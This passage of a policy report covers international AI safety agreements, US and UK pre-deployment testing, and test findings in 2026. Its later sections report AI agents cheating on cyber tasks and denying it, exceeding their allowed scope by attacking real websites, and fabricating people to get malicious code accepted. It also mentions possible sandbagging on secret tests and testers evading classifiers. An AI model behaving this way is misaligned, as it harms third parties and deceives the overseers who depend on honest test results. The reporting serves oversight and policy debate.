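- the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn and Synthesia;
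- four civil society groups, including LawZero, the AI safety organization of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The later list from the Government of the Netherlands has nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and leaves out Sakana AI and the civil society groups. The three governments probably joined after the first version. The Dutch page lists all nine governments as signing on 9 November, but that may be the date of the declaration.

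It is unclear whether Japan signed. According to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined the meeting online, called for international cooperation and spoke of hosting an AI summit soon. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 11 November that she had not signed. A signatory government's list deserves more weight than a news report that may reflect the first version, but only confirmation from Tokyo would settle the matter. The absence of Sakana AI, a Japanese company, could be due to a withdrawal or a clerical error.

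Attendance figures do not resolve the discrepancy, because some participants did not sign. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) counts representatives of eight countries at the meeting, which matches neither list. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. Macron nevertheless wrote on X that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities. He was either counting spoken support or overstating the result.

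China, Google and Meta also did not sign the Paris Call. Neither list includes xAI, Amazon, Nvidia or any Chinese company, and neither includes South Korea or India, which hosted earlier summits. Only five of the original Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) signed the Paris Call. Several of the new signatories are not frontier developers. Synthesia, for example, makes software for producing videos with AI presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have built. By signing, these companies show support, but the duties on frontier developers will make little difference to them.

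The missing signatories matter more for some commitments than for others. Anthropic can disclose its models' known risks whether or not Google does the same. But a common evaluation standard is much less useful if it leaves out Google's and Meta's models, and an alert system has a large gap if it excludes the two countries with the most advanced AI industries. Scott, writing for the Canadian news site BetaKit, questions how effective the Call can be without wider support, particularly from those two countries, and says it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

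### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA said the Call "lacks teeth", Stanciuc reports. The group had argued more broadly against voluntary principles in its essay on the seven chakras, predicting that companies would abandon, circumvent or ignore them. It wanted an international body to set common red lines and check that developers respected them, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to facilities. CeSIA accepted that data centres differ from nuclear plants, but argued that some of the same verification methods could work for both.

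Some evidence supports the prediction. CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* recounts that Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise, not to train or deploy a model until it had shown that its safeguards were sufficient. That promise resembled the one in Seoul. If a company known for its concern about safety can drop such a commitment, a much vaguer one is unlikely to restrain it when a valuable model is at stake.

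The text of the Paris Call also supports CeSIA's position, since it contains no risk limits, deadlines or penalties. A signatory could support no outside evaluation for a year and still plausibly argue that it had complied.

Macron defended a different part of the project, emphasizing independent public assessments, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The first two can be useful even without penalties. At present, two companies may test for the same danger with different questions, numbers of attempts and active safeguards, so a reader cannot tell which model is more dangerous. A standard format would largely solve this. It would especially help a country such as Sierra Leone, which could learn from test results without building a large testing body of its own.

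Shared alerts have a similar appeal. If one developer finds that its agents have learned to exploit a common piece of software, other developers can check their own agents the same day, and governments can warn whoever runs that software. Without shared alerts, the news can take months to get out. The Australian breach described earlier happened in June 2026 and became public only in September.

However, it is harder to get companies to share alerts voluntarily than to adopt common test formats. Every company benefits from its competitors' warnings, but a company that reports its own incident risks embarrassment, lawsuits and regulators' attention, so each has a reason to wait for others to go first. Aviation and cybersecurity have reduced this problem with confidential reporting and sometimes legal duties to report. The Paris signatories have so far agreed only to explore a mechanism.

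CeSIA is right that the Call would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. That is a weaker argument for rejecting the Call, because the alternative, an inspectorate modelled on nuclear inspections, is much further away. It would need the consent of the United States and China, and neither has accepted even this non-binding text. Common test methods would also be useful to any future inspectorate, which could not enforce a red line without an agreed way to measure whether a model had crossed it. The Call will have been worthwhile if the repository and the alert system are created, but as of early December 2026 both are still only plans.

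### The Manchester Compact

The British government wants the next large agreement to come from the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and that the planned "Manchester Compact" is named after the city that will host the summit. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first set out the idea in September, presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

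Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants countries to agree:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers are open about them and report incidents quickly.
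3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The guardrails on openness and independent checks largely overlap with the Paris Call but omit phrases such as "where appropriate", which may well return once negotiators start drafting. The first guardrail differs because it describes a result that no developer yet knows how to guarantee. Governments could agree on it as a goal, but a company could not honestly promise to achieve it.

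Companies have a smaller formal role in this plan than they had in Paris. On 28 November, Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and asked what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do. He also planned to speak to Altman. He has asked companies to be transparent and responsible, and has offered them independent evaluation by UK AISI, but the agreement he describes is between nations. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports his view that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. If he keeps to that, the companies will return to something like their position at Bletchley Park, where governments consulted them but did not ask for their signatures.

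Leaving companies out as signatories has the advantage of giving them less opportunity to soften the text. But states would then have to turn the Compact into duties for companies, through national law or separate agreements. Britain itself is putting the international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

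UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This could matter more than the wording of the Compact, because few governments can test a frontier model themselves. The offer depends on access to models that American companies own. It also depends on the US government, which has already sought to review such models before the British do.

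The plan is attractive because the G20 includes the United States and China, but their membership is also its main difficulty. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs both countries on board. The G20 works by consensus, so either one could block a text or insist on weakening it. France avoided that problem in November by going ahead with the governments and companies that were willing to sign, but this left out the United States, China and two of the largest developers.

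## How does a pre-deployment testing agreement work?

Under a pre-deployment testing agreement, government specialists tell a company what they found in its new model, and the company decides whether to release it. In the United States, the testing body cannot make a company hand over a model, and it cannot block or delay a release.

### One evaluation, step by step

A developer first negotiates with CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main federal point of contact for testing and its agreements with developers as voluntary. The government can invite a company to sign but cannot require it to. The terms may differ between companies because the centre signs with each one separately.

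Next, the developer gives the centre access to an unreleased model. The centre can ask for an early start and plenty of time, but it depends on the developer for both. When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, it mentioned no minimum testing period. Three days of testing and two months would both count as pre-deployment evaluation, although evaluators with only three days could easily miss what an unfamiliar model can do.

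The company also chooses which version of the model to supply. Developers often remove or reduce the safeguards for testing, but the centre can only request this, not require it. Ideally, testers would also get the public version, so that they could see how hard its safeguards are to bypass. A company may also keep training a model while the government tests it, in which case customers receive a slightly different version from the one tested. The centre can request the final version, but it cannot delay the release to test it.

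The government has the most freedom to decide what to test for, because its own staff run the tests. CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers might check whether a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software, or correct a novice's mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure. This focus leaves out many public concerns about AI, including its effects on children and jobs.

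An examiner may need classified information to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. The agreements allow for testing in classified settings, although CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts convened by the centre. The government controls access to the classified material, but it needs the developer's cooperation to run an unreleased model in a secure facility.

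The testers then report back to the company. The government's role is limited to what NIST calls "driving voluntary product improvements". If the testers find that a model can break into a company network without human help, the developer may strengthen its safeguards, postpone the release, or go ahead as planned because it considers the test unrealistic. The public may never find out which it chose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the first US testing agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

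The developer does not need the centre's approval to release the model. After release, the centre can test the model again with less help from the developer, because it can use the public version as any customer would. It still needs the developer to supply a version without safeguards. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the centre can test the model without an agreement. It has assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

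### How the centre and its agreements changed

The first US testing agreements, made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave NIST access to "major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agreements did not cover all frontier developers.

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025 but remained part of NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change under Trump's direction (NIST, 2025). The centre later renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms had changed, so it is unclear whether the government gained or lost access.

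The agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI closed much of the gap in coverage. Five companies then had agreements, but Meta did not. By 12 October 2026, the centre had changed its name for the second time, to CAISSI.

CAISI, a small office, currently has a mandate both to test AI systems and to promote American industry. It must evaluate American and foreign systems, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and track international competition. It must also represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", which might include rules that apply to the models it tests. Its staff could do both jobs honestly, but publishing a finding that an American model was dangerous would help the foreign regulators they are supposed to resist.

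The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. ABC News reports that one lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and that a replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the acting director. This turnover is a particular problem for voluntary testing because a company has to trust the people it gives an unreleased model to.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second route for testing. An earlier draft had asked for access up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, but Trump called off the signing. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), reduced this to 30 days.

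| | CAISSI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead body | A standards agency in the Commerce Department | Several departments; the NSA director makes the determination |
| Main concern | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber capabilities |
| Models | Those the company supplies under its agreement | Those above a classified threshold |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
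| Company's participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The order's section on frontier models assigns tasks only to government agencies, not to companies. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to complete two of these tasks. The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications, and CISA helps protect civilian networks.

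Their first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking and related work. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon would fall below the threshold, although CAISSI could still test for that danger under its own agreements.

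The second task was to design a voluntary framework together with developers. It was to let them do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose those partners, whose early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure.

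Under the order, the 30 days run up to the model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. News reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company gave hospitals and banks a month to prepare before the public launch, the government could see the model up to two months before the public did. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would also comply with the order.

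The order also rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a new law from Congress or an existing statute, which the order does not invoke. If that is right, the administration gave up little power by including the clause.

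The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a company may not know in advance whether its model is covered, because the criteria are secret. The firm also expects that voluntary terms could become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet once most of their competitors take part. The Congressional Research Service is more concerned that a major developer could decline to take part, that the government could define covered models too narrowly, or that the review could be too short to find the danger. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would be an attractive target for hackers.

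### The framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished the framework at the beginning of August 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed this on 3 August, but the official gave no details of the contents. Companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller ones reviewed the text at the White House the next day, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

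The White House did not plan to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that nothing in the order requires publication. A White House official defended the decision in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying that documents being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

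What outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the following terms:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion.
- It excludes open models, and adds that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- The government is to store models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of access.
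- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to share versions close to the ones they would release. This would reduce the risk that the released model differs from the tested one, but would leave less time to fix any problems the testers find.

Excluding open models is harder to justify on security grounds. Developers cannot recall these models after release, so reviewing a powerful one beforehand would be especially valuable. The government can test open models once they are public, but by then attackers have them too.

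Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the participating companies had commented on a draft, but the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final text at the August meeting, so they were essentially relying on memory. The final text contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release. Sources also said it remained unclear which models counted (one summarized the government's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean"), how companies should approach the government and who would review the models.

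The administration may have good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them to fall below the threshold. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to defend, because telling the public how long a review lasts, which agency receives the model and how a company can dispute a result would not help anyone cheat. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations whom Forlini quotes, objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

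The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the public still had not seen it. There was no sign of a public version in November.

### Can the government stop a release by other means?

CAISI has no authority to restrict a model, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out. But another part of the Commerce Department has used export law to do so. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

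CAISSI's testing does not appear to have prompted the shutdown. Amazon researchers had reportedly got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it for cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An anonymous senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July. According to Lutnick, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organizations.

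Two weeks after the shutdown began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light".

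The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organization, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly called the system a de facto and involuntary form of preapproval. OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, and few companies would treat the next request as optional.

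This still falls somewhat short of licensing. A licensing authority has published criteria, and a company that releases a product without a licence breaks the law. OpenAI would have broken no law by refusing, and GPT-5.6 reached the public within two weeks. Export controls are aimed at foreigners, and they stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. The government's considerable power to pressure a company that sells worldwide comes from outside the testing agreements.

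The pressure could also make the agreements less useful. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can trigger enforcement. A developer that expects a shutdown has reason to offer a model with its safeguards intact, or to offer it late. The article proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security be allowed to restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI, and that the threshold for review not depend on what companies volunteer. This would help, but a company would still know that its own test results could be used in the finding.

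### How the UK gets access without a law

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent. No British statute requires a company to give the institute an unreleased model, and the institute cannot veto a release. Its access came from the understanding reached at Bletchley Park and from negotiations with each company. The UK's later memoranda with developers provide a broader basis for cooperation but do not legally require access.

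The American and British arrangements differ most in how much power the government has over the developer. When CAISI asks an American company for a model, the company knows that the same government can restrict its exports. UK AISI has no comparable power over a developer based in California, so it has to offer something useful, mainly expert testing that the company would otherwise have to arrange itself. UK AISI can therefore lose access more easily, but companies may also be more candid with it, since what they tell British testers is less likely to get a model shut down.

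The British institute also has a wider remit than CAISI. Besides cyber, biological and chemical dangers, it studies whether models could escape human control and how well their safeguards withstand attack. CAISI's mandate does not rule out work on these topics but does not list them among the main risks.

The two bodies sometimes test models together. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment evaluation from when both were still called safety institutes, and another joint exercise from after the US centre became CAISI. Joint testing can spare a developer from answering the same questions twice, and it lets each government check the other's methods.

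The American framework may make British access less certain. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner". If British testers have to wait for the Americans to finish, as the White House wanted in September, they could receive a model only days before its release, even if the developer is willing to share it earlier.

### The dispute over independence

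Critics have questioned the independence of US testing, citing concerns about who designs the tests and who receives the results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. No outside expert can catch an error in the standard or the decisions. For example, if the benchmark overlooked a new kind of attack, the models best at that attack would score below the threshold.

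The order's wording is slightly less clear than this criticism suggests. Three departments share the job of developing the benchmark and setting the threshold. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, a phrase that could refer to the threshold, the decision on a particular model, or both. On any of these readings, the people who apply the standard belong to the same small group that wrote it.

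The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The proposal would make technical mistakes easier to find but would lengthen the review. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors and already has contracts with them, so they would be much less independent of the government than of the companies.

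The Atlantic Council would instead put CAISSI in charge of evaluation, arguing that a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent than an intelligence agency. That argument has weakened since July because CAISSI has moved closer to the White House.

On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer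 to decisions about AI.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think the small, poorly funded centre would gain influence, and perhaps funding, by working closer to the president.

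Both outcomes are possible. CAISI was never fully independent, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. The new arrangement removes some of the distance between the testers and the officials who negotiate with AI companies. An informal reporting line makes this worse, because it may leave no record if someone asks the testers to soften a conclusion. The White House could get faster advice without this risk by having the centre send each finding to the White House and the relevant committees of Congress at the same time.

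Outsiders have little published evidence for judging the centre's work. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News. The centre still publishes some work. NIST lists an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. But publishing an assessment of a Chinese model does not show whether the centre would publish an equally unfavourable one of an American model.

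The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it cited the new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised continued American leadership. It did not say whether White House officials can change or withhold the centre's findings.

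## What has government testing found, and has it changed what companies do?

Government testers have found flaws in the safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and the companies have fixed them. No government test result is publicly known to have led a company to delay or cancel a release, but most results are unpublished, so such a case could exist.

### How much is public

NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. It did not say how many CAISI had published, but the number appears to be small. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, but this may not be among the 40, because NIST was describing work under its agreements with developers.

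In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, reportedly told CAISI to pause even its limited public reporting on models while they implemented Executive Order 14409. This account comes from Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. In November, ABC News still described publication as stopped.

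Outsiders have also struggled to get documents about the testing framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was significantly better than earlier ones at simulated attacks with many steps. About a month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model on its two "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the model completed one range in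 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Test results can therefore go out of date within weeks, even when a model's name stays the same.

In July, the institute checked whether five frontier models cheated on cyber tasks. All five did, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). This is a problem for the testers because cheating can make a model appear more capable than it is. Published results like these help people who defend computer networks, but they do not show whether a developer changed anything in response.

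### Flaws that testers found and companies fixed

The best evidence that government testing has changed what companies do comes from two company accounts published on 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

| Tester and product | Access | Time | Findings | Response |
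|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then the released product | July 2025; number of days not stated | Two vulnerabilities | Fixed within one business day |
| UK AISI: biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Prototype safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies | May to August 2025, with roughly weekly meetings | More than a dozen reports | Changes to the product, to enforcement and to training |
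| CAISI and UK AISI: safeguards on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and design documents | Before and after release; number of days not stated | A range of weaknesses; number not stated | Patches, and one redesign |

CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and software on a person's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent had access to in a session and impersonated its user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. Its staff had seen the product before release, but they did this testing on the released version, so customers were already using it when OpenAI fixed the flaws.

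UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. OpenAI says the testers had inside information and were exempt from account bans, so ordinary attackers would have struggled to find some of the same failures.

At Anthropic, the testers focused on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for harmful content. One method of evading the classifiers exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

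The governments broadly supported the two companies' accounts of their cooperation, which both companies had reason to make flattering. NIST referred to "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work, and the AI Security Institute welcomed the two posts. Both agencies directed readers to the companies' websites for details. The public therefore knows about the flaws the companies chose to describe but has no comparable list of any they left unfixed.

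The two companies also agree that testers find more when they have deep access over a long period. OpenAI says continuing collaboration can be more valuable than a single evaluation before release. UK AISI spent more than three months on OpenAI's biological safeguards, whereas Executive Order 14409 provides for at most 30 days with a model before the model goes to trusted partners. A month may be enough to measure what a model can do, but much of the benefit in 2025 came from also testing the fixes.

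All these fixes were a fairly small burden for the companies. Repairing a filter takes engineers' time and makes the product easier to defend, while a company that withholds a model could lose much of its lead over competitors. The 2025 cases are good evidence that companies listen to government testers when the burden is small, but they don't show what a company would do if the testers' finding meant giving up a release.

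### Models that testers received late or not at all

UK AISI had trouble getting access to models from the start. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the institute their models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Access improved later that year, as the joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 showed.

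The next prominent complaint came in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments with the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro that March. Google had published safety information only weeks after the release, and the signatories said it had not made clear what part governments had played in testing. The company replied that it was honouring its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked the model, but did not say when the institute had received it.

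In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

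On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's request for the US to review models first had come from Cairncross's office. Neither company answered a request for confirmation from the news site ITPro (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*). The models were already on sale by then, so British testers could use the public versions but could no longer look for problems before release.

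It is unclear why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release testing. A senior US official told Politico that reviewing American companies' models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or it allowed British testing once the Americans had finished. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident at UK AISI in July, which may be enough to explain the decision.

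The British government announced on 12 October that its testers would keep their early access. AI minister Kanishka Narayan was "very confident" that they would be able to test the latest models, but said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on other countries' technology (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). His caution was sensible, because a request from the White House had interrupted British testing even though no one had amended or cancelled an agreement.

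### Tests that reached real systems

The July incident began as a routine cyber evaluation in which UK AISI gave AI agents simulated networks to break into. The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems (AI Security Institute, *Incident Report*, 2026).

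Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AI agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

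According to OpenAI (2026), the evaluation started on 25 July, and nobody noticed the activity until 28 July. The institute contained it within about an hour of detecting it and told OpenAI on 3 August, six days later. Some delay is understandable while investigators establish what happened, but a company that took six days to warn a government about such an incident would face criticism.

The instructions told the agents which simulated networks to attack but did not specify how they could use the internet. According to The Record, the institute accepted that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident, but also described some of the behaviour as novel and potentially deceptive. Unclear instructions are probably only part of the explanation. In October 2026, UK AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that when it replayed the scenario, telling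 the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make the model attack less often.

Private testing had similar failures, including the four cases that Anthropic reported. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real website with the same name and broke into it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, believing the upload was part of a simulation. A mistake in a contractor's setup had connected the models to the internet. OpenAI reported an almost identical case at Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company, where a model mistook a real website for its practice target.

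Government testing caused some of this risk, because a realistic test may need both a model without safeguards and a connection to the outside world. An agreement that provides this access should also specify who monitors the model, when testing must stop and how soon the developer must hear about a problem. NIST's announcement of its May 2026 agreements does not mention containment.

Anthropic responded by tightening containment and monitoring and pausing some outside evaluations. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents outside UK AISI, initially for eight weeks. METR may see records from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. These terms are much more specific than the White House accord's clause on auditors. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards,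 how testers handle passwords and other credentials, and when they must stop.

Mythos 5.1 may also have been an improvement. eWeek cites an Anthropic assessment that found severely harmful actions in about 30% of the new model's simulation runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor. No published evidence shows how much of the drop was due to UK AISI's findings. Unfortunately, the institute, which had exposed the behaviour, did not get to test the new model before its release.

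### What a check before release can miss

Pre-deployment agreements treat a model as dangerous only once it is released to the public. That made more sense when models mainly answered questions, because an unreleased chatbot had few users. An agent that writes code and operates computers can do damage as soon as its developer starts using it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes OpenAI strengthening its internal defences for this reason.

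The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is necessary but cannot be the main form of control. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting Mythos Preview work as an agent more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Problems that develop over long tasks across a network are hard to trigger in a day. The institute recommends deploying models in stages, monitoring them continuously, and requiring new authorization as their use expands.

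A government could change its agreements to ask for access before a model's first wide internal use instead of its first public release. But a developer may use many versions internally, and an agency with CAISI's budget could not test them all. Asking developers to report promptly on what happens during internal use would be more practical. The government would then know which models most needed testing, although it would depend on developers to notice incidents and report them honestly.

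### Has a result ever changed a release?

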